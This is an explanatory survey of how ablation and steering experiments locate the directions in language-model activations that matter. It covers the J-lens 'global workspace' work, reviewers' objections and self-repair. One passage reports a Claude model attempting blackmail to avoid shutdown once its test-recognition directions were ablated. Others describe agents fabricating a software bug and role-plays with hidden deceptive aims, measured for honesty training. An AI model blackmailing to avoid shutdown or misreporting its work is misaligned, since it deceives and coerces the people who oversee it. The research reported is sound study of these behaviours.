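# How far ablation studies of language models find all the directions in activation space that matter

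## Directions in a model's activations and how they are removed or added

In an ablation study of a language model, a researcher deletes part of the model's internal state while the model processes text, then compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. If the output changes, the deleted part evidently contributed to it. But removing a set of directions from the internal state without changing the model's behaviour usually does not show that the model doesn't use them. The reasons start with what a direction is and what removing one does.

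### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Qwen 3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, has 24 layers, and Llama 3.3 70B, a larger one from Meta, has 80. At each layer and token position, the model computes a list of numbers called the activation. In Llama 3.3 70B, this list has 8,192 entries, so it is a vector, an arrow in 8,192-dimensional space with a length and a direction.

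Most of the experiments discussed here edit the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector holds little beyond the identity of the current token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and uses those scores to choose the next token.

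That final step shows why a property need not sit in any single entry of the list. Each vocabulary token has its own vector. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) explains that the token's score depends on the dot product of that vector with the residual stream, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For a vector v of length one, the dot product h·v measures how far the activation h extends along v. Earlier layers also take in the stream through weighted sums of this kind. A weighted sum over all 8,192 entries takes no more computation than picking out entry 517, so training does little to favor keeping a property in one entry, and researchers look for directions instead. A single activation extends along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025)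 gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose activation would extend far along directions for "peak", "pyramid" and "tallness".

The linear representation hypothesis turns this picture into a general claim about how models store concepts, or "features". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) set two conditions for a linear representation. Composition as addition means that when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors. Intensity as scaling means that a stronger feature contributes a longer vector in the same direction. Together they give

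h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

where each w is a feature's direction and each x its strength.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version already has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models lay out in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because a failure to find a direction for one feature doesn't rule out directions for others. The survey also includes a case where researchers first missed a direction because they had described the feature in the wrong terms. They trained a small model on records of the board game Othello, then trained linear classifiers to read from its activations whether the piece on a square was black or white.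 The classifiers were only 62–75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers trained them to read whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent.

Superposition further complicates removing a direction. A model has to represent far more features than its residual stream has dimensions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) states the hypothesis that the model fits them in by using directions that are not at right angles to each other. If so, deleting one feature's direction also slightly weakens the features whose directions overlap with it.

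### Estimating a direction and editing along it

The commonest way to find a direction is the difference in means. A researcher collects activations on two sets of prompts, A with the property of interest and B without it, averages each set, subtracts, and scales the result to length one:

v = (mean of A − mean of B) / ‖mean of A − mean of B‖

In a toy model whose activations have only two entries, the average activation might be (4, 1) for formal prompts and (0, 1) for casual prompts. The difference is (4, 0), which scales to the unit vector v = (1, 0). With equally many prompts of each kind, the overall mean μ is (2, 1), whose component along v is 2. A new prompt produces the activation h = (3, 4), whose component along v is 3. The three standard edits change h as follows.

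| Edit | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (h·v)v | (3, 4) − 3(1, 0) = (0, 4) |
| Mean ablation | h − ((h − μ)·v)v | (3, 4) − 1(1, 0) = (2, 4) |
| Steering with strength 2 | h + 2v | (3, 4) + 2(1, 0) = (5, 4) |

Ablation sets an activation's component along a direction v to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average value, and steering adds to it. All three leave the rest of the activation unchanged. To remove several directions, a researcher replaces them with mutually perpendicular ones that span the same subspace and subtracts the activation's component along each. Papers often use "ablation" for either zero or mean replacement, although the choice can affect the result.

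The difference in means has its own assumptions. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out that shifting every activation by the same vector is the ideal way to turn one set of activations into the other only if the two sets have the same shape and spread and differ only in their centres. In the models they plotted, the activations fell into clusters. The estimated direction can also reflect other differences between the two sets of prompts. If formal prompts also tend to be longer, the direction will contain some length. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) attributes this contamination to superposition and finite data.

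### One case from start to finish

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, applied the whole procedure to Llama 3.3 70B. Given 100 requests with a mildly awkward premise, such as a cheerful reply to a grieving friend, the model answered some and asked a clarifying question in response to 42. Jalal-Kamali recorded the residual stream at layer 40, at the last token before the reply, and split the prompts in half. One half was used to compute the direction, which was the difference between the mean activation for prompts that led to a clarifying question and the mean for the rest. The other half was used to test it.

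Jalal-Kamali first steered the model by adding multiples of v, from −12 to +12, at layer 40. The residual stream there had a median length of 12.1, so the largest additions were about as long as a typical activation. The share of clarifying questions on the 50 test prompts rose with every step, from 0% at −12 to 40% with no steering and 86% at +12.

For the ablation, Jalal-Kamali removed the component along v at all 80 layers, because later layers can write it back if it is removed at only one. Clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 of 50. With the two halves swapped, they fell from 23 to 5. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), which suggests that the method had found a stable direction.

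Part of what v represents may be the ambiguity of the request, mixed with the disposition to ask about it. A classifier trained on the activations of a much smaller Llama model, which had written none of these replies, could predict which prompts would draw a question with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, where chance is 0.5. Those prompts were more ambiguous, and the activations of any competent model reflect that.

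### Sufficient, necessary, and the only one

Steering suggests that a direction is sufficient for a behaviour, and ablation suggests that it is necessary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) strictly defines a component as necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when that component alone is active. Hardly any experiment meets this standard. In the Llama case, adding the direction worked on prompts that were already awkward, with the rest of the activation in place, and the model still asked some clarifying questions after the ablation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the weaker claim that ablation suggests necessity for the kind of input tested and steering suggests sufficiency in a given context. Steering may also skip the computation that would normally produce the feature, so successful steering does not show that the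 model ever produces the feature by itself.

Necessity is the weaker inference when the model holds the same information in more than one place. *["Many Are My Names"* (2026)]] 

explains the problem for features found with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions. If several directions carry one behaviour, removing one leaves the others at work, and the ablation understates its role. Steering does not run into this difficulty, *Many Are My Names* argues, because it adds signal and does not depend on the other carriers being absent.

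Steering along a direction and ablating it can give different results. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) took the axes along which activations vary most and selected, at each layer, the one that best separated two languages. In Qwen 3.5-2B, 89% of the characters in the undisturbed Chinese output were Chinese. Steering towards English at layer 18 reduced this to 0.3%, and such steering worked across much of the network. Mean ablation of the axis in early and middle layers left the share close to 89%, and it fell to 17.6% only when the axis was ablated at the final layer. The early ablations alone might have suggested that the model did not use the axis. Srivastav ablated the axis at one layer at a time, so later layers could have restored it, and does not treat even the final-layer result as proof that the axis is strictly necessary.

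Neither test shows that a direction is the only one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an intervention supports a claim about the edit's effect on the tested prompts, but doesn't establish whether the edited part is the mechanism. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give a mathematical reason in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. A small push αv changes the output scores by roughly αJv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each score responds to each entry of the activation. If some nonzero vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv, so v + n has the same effect as v in this approximation. The argument covers only small pushes, and J varies from prompt to prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may affect another.

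Their experiments support the same conclusion, but less strongly. For traits such as formality and politeness, they compared a difference-in-means vector with one along the direction of greatest variance in the activations. The two usually produced similar scores. In one pair, for sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. But two vectors that barely changed the sentiment score would also have similar effects, so the match is meaningful only to the extent that both vectors steered the model.

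### Why a random direction has to fail

Any large enough edit to the residual stream will change what a model writes. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), steering along random directions lowered average accuracy over 11 tasks, in most settings by 8 to 16 percentage points. A researcher who reports that steering changed a behaviour therefore has to show that steering by the same amount along a random direction would not have changed it too.

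Random directions work well as controls because in high dimensions they are almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand. The typical cosine is about 1/√d for d dimensions, or 0.02 when d is 2,048. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that spread, 0 ± 0.02, for Qwen3-4B. In Srivastav's control, steering from English to Chinese produced 99.4% Chinese characters along the language axis and 2.7% along a random vector of equal length. Other results are much closer. On a set of multilingual mathematics problems, *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a score of 65.87 with the real language vectors and 62.43 with random ones of matched length. The real vectors scored higher in 10 of 12 languages, but only the small difference of 3.44 points can be attributed to their language content.

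Matching the size of a random control edit to the real one is harder for ablation. Ablation removes the activation's component along the chosen direction, and for a random direction in 8,192 dimensions that component is typically about one ninetieth of the activation's length. Jalal-Kamali's random ablation left the clarifying questions nearly unchanged, at 19 and 23 of 50, but it probably also removed much less than the real ablation. It did change the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies. A stricter control would subtract a random vector as long as the component that the real ablation removed.

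### Which directions matter

A direction matters here, or is load-bearing, if the model uses its content, so that corrupting it, alone or with others, changes the output on some inputs. If two directions hold the same fact and a later layer needs only one of them, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both changes the answer, so both are load-bearing. An ablation with no effect therefore shows only that the model can do without the removed directions for that behaviour, on those inputs, with everything else intact. The result also depends on where the researcher looks for an effect. Part of the residual stream is used for later tokens, and *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* warns that measures based on output will miss computation in directions only weakly aligned with the current token scores.

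A style direction is a load-bearing direction that changes wording, tone, register or format but leaves task performance intact. Corrupting a general-computation direction lowers performance on many unrelated tasks. Srivastav's language axis looks like a style direction under moderate steering but not under strong steering. On 200 easy science questions, Qwen 3.5-2B scored 92.0% without steering. Moderate steering made it reason in Chinese 98% of the time and cut the score to 80.5%, mostly because 26 replies contained no valid final answer; accuracy on the other 174 was 92.5%. Under strong steering, every reply contained Chinese and none contained a valid answer. Researchers can learn little from damage at that strength about what the direction normally does.

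Researchers disagree about how many of the directions that matter ablation can find. One view is that a few directions carry a function and ablation finds them. The best support for this comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which reports that a component with 6–7% of the variance in a concept's vector drives the model's ability to name the concept. A second view is that ablation systematically undercounts directions, because models hold spare copies and later layers repair the damage. A third is that fixed directions are the wrong unit to count. Hewitt (2026) supports this view in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* with a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths.

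## The view that a few directions carry a function: the J-space experiments

One example of the view that a few directions carry a function is the 2024 claim that a single direction controls whether chat models refuse requests. Later work found several directions that control refusal.

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic made a much broader case for this view in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that a Claude model can report and reason with only a small part of what its activations contain, and that this part lies along directions tied to single vocabulary tokens. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that a little of the brain's activity becomes available to many processes at once while the rest runs unnoticed. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026),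 illustrates the difference by contrasting planning where to go shopping with adjusting one's posture. The paper's interventions are more relevant than this analogy to the question of how many directions matter.

### One vector for each token

Suppose a researcher adds a tiny vector to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and token position t. Later layers process the change, and the final-layer stream shifts slightly at positions t′ ≥ t. For small enough changes, the Jacobian ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t) describes this shift, with the final stream in place of the output scores.

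This matrix differs from prompt to prompt. If a sentence asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a push towards "France" may mostly raise the score of "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues wanted the model's general disposition to say "France", without the use that one prompt makes of the concept, so they took an average:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t) over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

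They used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the models' training data. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main subject, they stopped one layer short of the end because the last layer sometimes added noise. The average is a square matrix, J(ℓ), for each layer ℓ. They multiplied it by W, the fixed unembedding matrix that turns the final stream into token scores. Each row of the product W·J(ℓ) is one vocabulary token's J-lens vector at layer ℓ. Moving an activation along the vector for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average over contexts, to output "spider" now or later.

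A researcher reads an activation with the J-lens by scoring it against every row and listing the top tokens. While Sonnet 4.5 processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the larger Opus 4.5 processes "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the lists include 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers, in the order that the calculation requires.

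An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to the middle layers, as if they used the same coordinates as the last layer. It recovers many of the same words as the J-lens in later layers and fewer in earlier ones. On questions with an unstated intermediate step, removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit-lens vector for the same word. Ablation with the logit lens alone would therefore have underestimated how much the model relied on the concept.

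### Sparse sums rather than a subspace

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and the J-lens vectors typically span the whole stream. Any activation can therefore be written as a weighted sum of them. If the J-space were the subspace they span, it would contain every activation and leave no remainder to compare it with.

Gurnee and colleagues instead define the J-space as the set of points that are a weighted sum of at most k J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. They usually set k to 25 or less.

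A toy stream with two dimensions could have the J-lens vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.71, −0.71). With k = 1, its J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The activation (3, 1) lies on none of them. Its J-space component is the nearest point on any ray, (3, 0), and the remainder is (0, 1). A subspace contains the sum of any two of its points. This J-space contains (3, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum, (3, 1), so it is not a subspace.

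The example also shows that a remainder "outside the J-space" can lie exactly along a J-lens vector. The remainder (0, 1) does, and it counts as remainder only because k = 1 allows just one vector. With k = 2 there would be no remainder. The researchers call their choice of k = 25 somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because, at a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors improve the approximation of the activation by more than random directions would. Together these vectors explain at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what the same number of random directions explains. To find them, the researchers use gradient pursuit, which adds vectors step by step, because trying every set of 25 tokens would take far too long.

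### Swapping one concept for another

If the model computes with these vectors, exchanging one for another should change its conclusions. For "spider" and "ant", Gurnee and colleagues put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V. They computed the activation's coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the combination of the two vectors closest to h. Then they exchanged the two coordinates:

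h′ = h + V(c with its entries exchanged − c)

The swap leaves everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged. Applying it at every token position changed the answer to the question about legs from 8 to 6. In a rhyming couplet, replacing the planned last word "fight" with "light" also changed the word before it, from "coming" to "morning". The swap was also tested on 50 two-hop questions, which require the model to infer an unstated fact and then use it. It produced the answer implied by the new concept in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

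Swapping the two animals took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the two answers, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer. If the animal swap worked because the vector for "ant" contains some of "six", and so supplied the answer directly, the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

### The small component and the large remainder

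Successful swaps show that J-lens vectors can change an answer, but other directions representing the same concept might change it equally well. To compare the two, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without using the J-lens. They recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a sum of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The sum, called the J-space component, accounted for a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance.

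In the first test, the model chose an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers swapped its choice for another item, using either component of the concept vectors, and checked whether the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

The second test used 90 two-hop questions. For each unstated intermediate concept, such as China, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average over all intermediate concepts. A sum of 25 J-lens vectors typically explained 10–15% of the resulting vector. The test now counted as a success if the model's top answer became the one implied by the new concept.

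| Test | Raw J-lens vectors | J-space component | Remainder | Remainder, J-space clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-hop questions | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The clamped column shows how well the remainder works when it cannot act through the J-space. If a researcher swaps the remainder for China with the remainder for France, a later layer could detect France and write it into the J-space, which would then produce the answer. The remainder could also affect the answer without going through the J-space. To separate these possibilities, the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run, so that France could not enter there. The success rate on the two-hop questions fell from 28% to 6%, which rules out a large independent route from the remainder to the answer, at least for these concepts and questions.

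The model may still use the remainder, however. If later layers read it and rewrite its content into the J-space, then it is an earlier stage of the same computation, and corrupting it changes the answer on some questions. The model would then depend on the remainder, even though its effect passes through the J-space. The clamp also keeps the original concept, China, active at full strength in the J-space, which gives the model conflicting evidence. A spare copy of France that might have been enough with the J-space inactive could be outweighed by China.

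The 59% in the naming test also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers rescaled all the edits to the same length. A component with 6–7% of a vector's variance has only about a quarter of its length, so rescaling enlarged it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The comparison shows that later layers respond far more strongly to J-space directions per unit of length, but not how much effect the component has at its original size. The spider swap is better evidence on that point, because it exchanged coordinates that the activation already had.

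In a further test, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations. They then injected a concept during the user's message and asked the model what it detected. The model reported the concept nearly as often when they injected its J-space component as when they injected the raw J-lens vector. It rarely did so when they injected the remainder, even at strengths several times larger, so a weak signal can't explain the difference.

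### Ablating the ten most active vectors

The swaps targeted one concept at a time, but Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed much of the J-space at once. At each token position in a band of layers, they zeroed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They spared the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens in an unablated run, to disrupt the reasoning without simply blocking the answer. The light, medium and heavy ablations covered different ranges of layers, and a control ablated random directions over the medium range.

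The intact model answered the two-hop questions almost perfectly, and heavy ablation cut its accuracy to near zero. On ordinary text, the same ablations disturbed most next-token predictions much less. Where they did change a prediction, the model tended to stay fluent but give a more generic continuation, such as one that no longer reflected the topic of a medical paper. The researchers then ran fourteen tasks.

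| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even under heavy ablation | MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage), sentiment classification, CoLA (judging whether a sentence is acceptable English), odd-one-out |
| Performance well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop reasoning, TriviaQA (general knowledge), analogies, Caesar ciphers, summarization, translation, sonnets |
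| Much smaller loss with written reasoning than with a direct answer | GSM8K (school mathematics problems), run both ways |

The GSM8K result fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results. When the model writes these results out, later positions can read them from the text, so the model has less to hold internally.

This is good evidence that a small part of the activation matters a lot for some tasks. The evidence that the other tasks don't need it is weaker. A typical position has about 25 active J-lens vectors, so removing ten can leave most of them in place. The ablation also spares the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens. In sentiment classification and MMLU, the answer is one of a few labels, which will usually be among those ten, so the ablation would spare the label's vector at the position where the model answers. This can't explain the whole pattern, because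 the ablation would often spare the answers to TriviaQA questions too, and scores there fell sharply.

The random control was probably a milder edit, as in Jalal-Kamali's Llama experiment. Zeroing overlapping vectors separately also doesn't exactly remove the subspace they span. In a separate experiment on how the model describes experience, the researchers did match the size of the control edits, and those controls had little effect.

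The researchers got a similarly selective result by ablating attention heads instead of directions. Attention heads move information between token positions. The researchers picked the 1% of middle-layer heads that relayed J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully, and set their outputs to zero. The rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09, while ablating random heads from the same layers caused no drop. The model's top next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

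### How complete a list of directions can be

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of a trained behaviour their list of directions accounted for. They fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 to write short ethical reflections when interrupted during a task, then tested its honesty without interrupting it. The test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one. They asked the model for a progress report and scored its dishonesty from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). The average score was 0.25 before fine-tuning and 0.07 after.

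The researchers looked for the tokens whose J-lens activity had risen most and kept the 176 that related to ethics or reflection. Ablating the vectors for those tokens raised the trained model's score back to 0.22 and left the original model's score at 0.25. For this behaviour, the list contained nearly all the directions that mattered.

A second benchmark had 100 role-plays in which the instructions gave the model a hidden deceptive aim. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. The researchers made a new list of 63 vectors in the same way and ablated them in both models, which raised the score to 0.48 in the original model and 0.23 in the trained one. This narrowed the gap between the models from 0.33 to 0.25. The paper suggests that the rest of the improvement depends on J-space content missing from the list, or on changes that the lens doesn't capture.

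The same method found the directions behind nearly all of one behaviour but only a modest part of another, and only the ablation showed this difference. The list of tokens that succeeded is also rather long for the view that a few directions carry a function, although many of the tokens probably express overlapping ideas.

### Concepts that the J-lens misses

The J-lens supplies one vector per vocabulary token, so a concept that takes several tokens has no vector of its own. For example, "blackmail" appears in the readout only as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a substitute, the template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words. Claude wrote passages leading up to each word without using it, and the researchers averaged the activations at the point where the word would come next. They then subtracted the average for the other words and corrected for the directions in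 which activations vary a lot whatever the word.

J-lens swaps succeeded less often on questions with longer intermediate concepts, which ranged from one to four tokens, while template-lens swaps worked about equally well at every length. For example, when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the template vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors for the first token of each name did not. The model therefore uses directions that ablating J-lens vectors would not test.

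Swaps can also fail for concepts that have their own token. To test generalization, the researchers made one swap, such as France for China, and asked about the country's capital, language and continent. If many parts of the model use the same vector, all the answers should change to match. Of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 succeeded. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

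Failures clustered where the original concept's J-lens vector had been only weakly active before the swap. For number words, the swap results don't decide between two explanations. The model may handle small integers outside the J-space, which would mean that the J-space really is limited to certain functions. Or it may hold them in a shared form that the vectors for number tokens don't match, which would mean that the lens is inaccurate.

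A comparison with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features suggests that the lens is at least somewhat inaccurate. The researchers measured how strongly the next layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, responds to different directions. In the middle layers, the block responded roughly ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions, but no more strongly to the output directions of individual neurons than to random ones. This supports the claim that J-lens vectors are special. In the early part of the band, however, the block amplified the SAE features most closely aligned with the J-space even more than the J-lens vectors. The researchers infer that those features may lie closer to the directions the model actually uses.

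The method also has a gap in roughly the first third of the network, where J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Those layers may not yet contain concepts of this kind, or the averaged Jacobian may work poorly so far from the output. Some information also affects the output without passing through the J-space. For example, a swap from Spanish to French changes which language the model names but not which language it writes in, and the model breaks lines at the right width even though no character count appears in the readout.

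### Objections from the invited reviewers

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from outside researchers whom Anthropic asked to comment on the work. In his review, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, accepts the central claim that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and finds the two-hop and rhyming swaps especially convincing. His objections concern how well the J-lens captures that memory.

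A J-lens vector only approximates the model's own direction for a concept, so ablating it removes only part of the concept. Suppose the model stores a concept along the unit vector u with strength a, and the J-lens vector is a unit vector v whose cosine similarity with u is 0.7. Ablation turns au into a(u − 0.7v), whose component along u is a(1 − 0.7²) = 0.51a. About half of the signal survives, and if half is enough for later layers, the output won't change. Subtracting a larger multiple of v can cancel the component along u completely, but it leaves an error at right angles to u that is about as long as the original signal. Nanda sees the same trade-off in steering against a concept, which may make up for an incomplete ablation but also pushes the activation along the error in the vector.

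Nanda found a case of this kind himself, in experiments with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model whose vocabulary includes tokens for many Chinese phrases. Four of these tokens, with meanings such as "what does it mean", tended to appear in the readout on ambiguous sentences. Given the prompt "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally recognised the pun. When the researchers steered against the four tokens, it tended to take the sentence literally and explain the nutritional benefits of eggs.

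This steering lowered the model's rate of recognising the context more than the control steering did, across puns, rhymes and wordplay, with two prompts of each kind and 50 replies per prompt. Ablating the same tokens had little effect. If Nanda's team had only ablated the tokens, they would probably have concluded that the tokens did nothing. But the evidence is preliminary. Steering can damage a model in ways that look like the loss of a specific ability, and the team chose the strongest steering at which the replies remained coherent.

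Nanda's review also argues that shared directions are useful mainly for concepts that many parts of a model write and read. If only one circuit writes a piece of information and only one other circuit reads it, the two can use a private direction. The J-lens averages over many contexts, so it favours vectors with a general effect on output and may miss private directions. This would explain why the model can still do some well-practised tasks after the ablation, even though it must represent the information they require somewhere.

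A third objection concerns behaviour measured from long texts that the model writes. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Without ablation, it wrote that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs and attempted blackmail in none of 180. After they ablated the J-lens vectors for 28 tokens related to tests and fiction, it called the scenario a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

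The paper presents this as evidence that recognising the test had restrained the model. Nanda notes that the ablation may only have stopped the model from writing certain words. A model that can't write "this is a test" also can't read that sentence back and reason from it, so its behaviour could change even if its internal recognition had played no direct part. He still expects some real effect, because the model never resorted to blackmail even in the runs without the ablation that didn't mention a test. But the two-hop swaps are cleaner evidence because they measure a single next token.

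The team partly replicated the results on Qwen. Swaps had a weak positive effect on what the model reported, and the multilingual and typo-correction tests worked. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-hop questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate, the opposite of what one would expect from the paper's account. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related. Until someone tests a stronger open model on harder questions, the best evidence for this part of the view comes from Claude.

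Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, raise a selection problem in the same collection. The J-lens picks out vectors by their effect on future output, so it would not be surprising if those vectors were unusually influential. They might influence later processing through many unrelated mechanisms and have little else in common. The group also expects any real workspace to hold concepts rather than tokens, with one representation for a dog where the vocabulary has "Dog", "DOG" and "chien". If they are right, the number of J-lens vectors found in an activation is not a count of the directions the model uses.

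### An independent test of what lies outside

Soon after the paper appeared, Pranav Viswanath tested whether content outside the J-space has effects of its own, using Llama 3.3 70B and a J-lens at layer 53 of 80. Viswanath built concept vectors for words such as "elephants" and "secrecy", split each into a J part and a non-J part, rescaled both to the original length, and injected them separately. Viswanath then asked the model whether it noticed a thought. A separate natural language autoencoder translated the same activations into text.

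In the cleanest condition, the model named the concept in 80% of trials with the J part and in none with the non-J part, while the autoencoder named it in every trial with either part. Viswanath also combined the J part of one concept with the non-J part of another. In 12 trials with six such pairs, the model named a concept three times, each time the one that supplied the J part.

The non-J part still affected the output. Over 32 trials on neutral text, injecting it raised the log-probability of the concept's own word by an average of 13.7 to 21.1, depending on the settings. An increase of 13.7 multiplies the word's probability by almost a million, though from a very small starting value. If the result holds up, directions can strongly affect what the model is likely to write without affecting what it can report, and an experiment that measured only reports would miss them.

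How far this bears on the J-space depends on where Viswanath drew the boundary. Viswanath defined the J part as the projection onto the r strongest directions of the J-lens, which span a linear subspace, rather than as a sum of a few token vectors. With r = 200 and 16 concepts, the result was the reverse of the one above. The model named the concept from the non-J part about half the time and never from the J part. Viswanath then tried a range of values for r and chose 2,000, which gave the clearest separation. At that setting, the J part held about 30% of the vectors' squared length. A random 2,000-dimensional subspace of Llama's 8,192 dimensions would hold 24%, so the J part held little more of the concept than expected by chance.

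The boost to the concept's own word is also a little suspicious. J-lens vectors are defined as the directions that make a word more likely, so an effect of that size suggests that the split left many such directions in the non-J part. Viswanath reports that the ability to name a concept changed smoothly with r. The autoencoder also sometimes produced made-up details, and in an early trial on line counting, with natural activations, it never gave the exact count. All the main results come from vectors that Viswanath inserted into the model at one layer, so they don't show how often Llama produces influential content of this kind by itself.

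## The view that ablation undercounts: spare copies and repair

Viswanath's injections suggest that content can affect a model's output even where one method detects nothing. On the view that ablation undercounts, researchers also miss content that they have removed, because the rest of the model compensates for the loss. If so, finding no effect from removing one direction is weak evidence that the direction doesn't matter.

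### One fact held twice

Suppose a layer writes the same fact along two perpendicular directions, A and B, with strengths a and b. A later layer computes y = min(1, a + b), the sum of the two strengths capped at 1.

| Removed | y when a = 1, b = 1 | y when a = 1, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

When there are two full copies, a researcher who tests one direction at a time scores both as useless, even though the output depends entirely on the pair. If the second copy, B, is weaker, the researcher finds A, attributes 0.6 of the output to it, and misses B.

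Steering against A can reveal an effect on the output that ablating A does not. Ablation lowers a from 1 to 0, but B still saturates the output. Subtracting 2 from a instead gives a = −1, which cancels B, so y falls to 0. This is another possible explanation of Nanda's pun experiment, in which steering against four tokens worked and ablating them did not.

Whether ablation misses a spare copy depends largely on how the researcher chose the direction. If a and b always rise together, the average activation is (1, 1) when the fact is present and (0, 0) when it is absent. The difference in means then points along (1, 1), and removing that direction deletes both copies. Spare copies within one layer are therefore mainly a problem for researchers who test separate candidates one at a time, such as J-lens vectors or SAE features. Using the difference in means does not protect against a copy at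 another token position, or one that a later layer computes only after the ablation.

### The Hydra effect

Researchers first measured this kind of late compensation, known as self-repair, in older models. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model at Google DeepMind on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output itself adds to the score of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

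For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, though it should be at least as large if later layers built on the ablated layer. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recomputed every layer's direct effect after each ablation. In their main example, when they removed the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

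One suspected cause of this redundancy had been dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups, but this model was trained without dropout.

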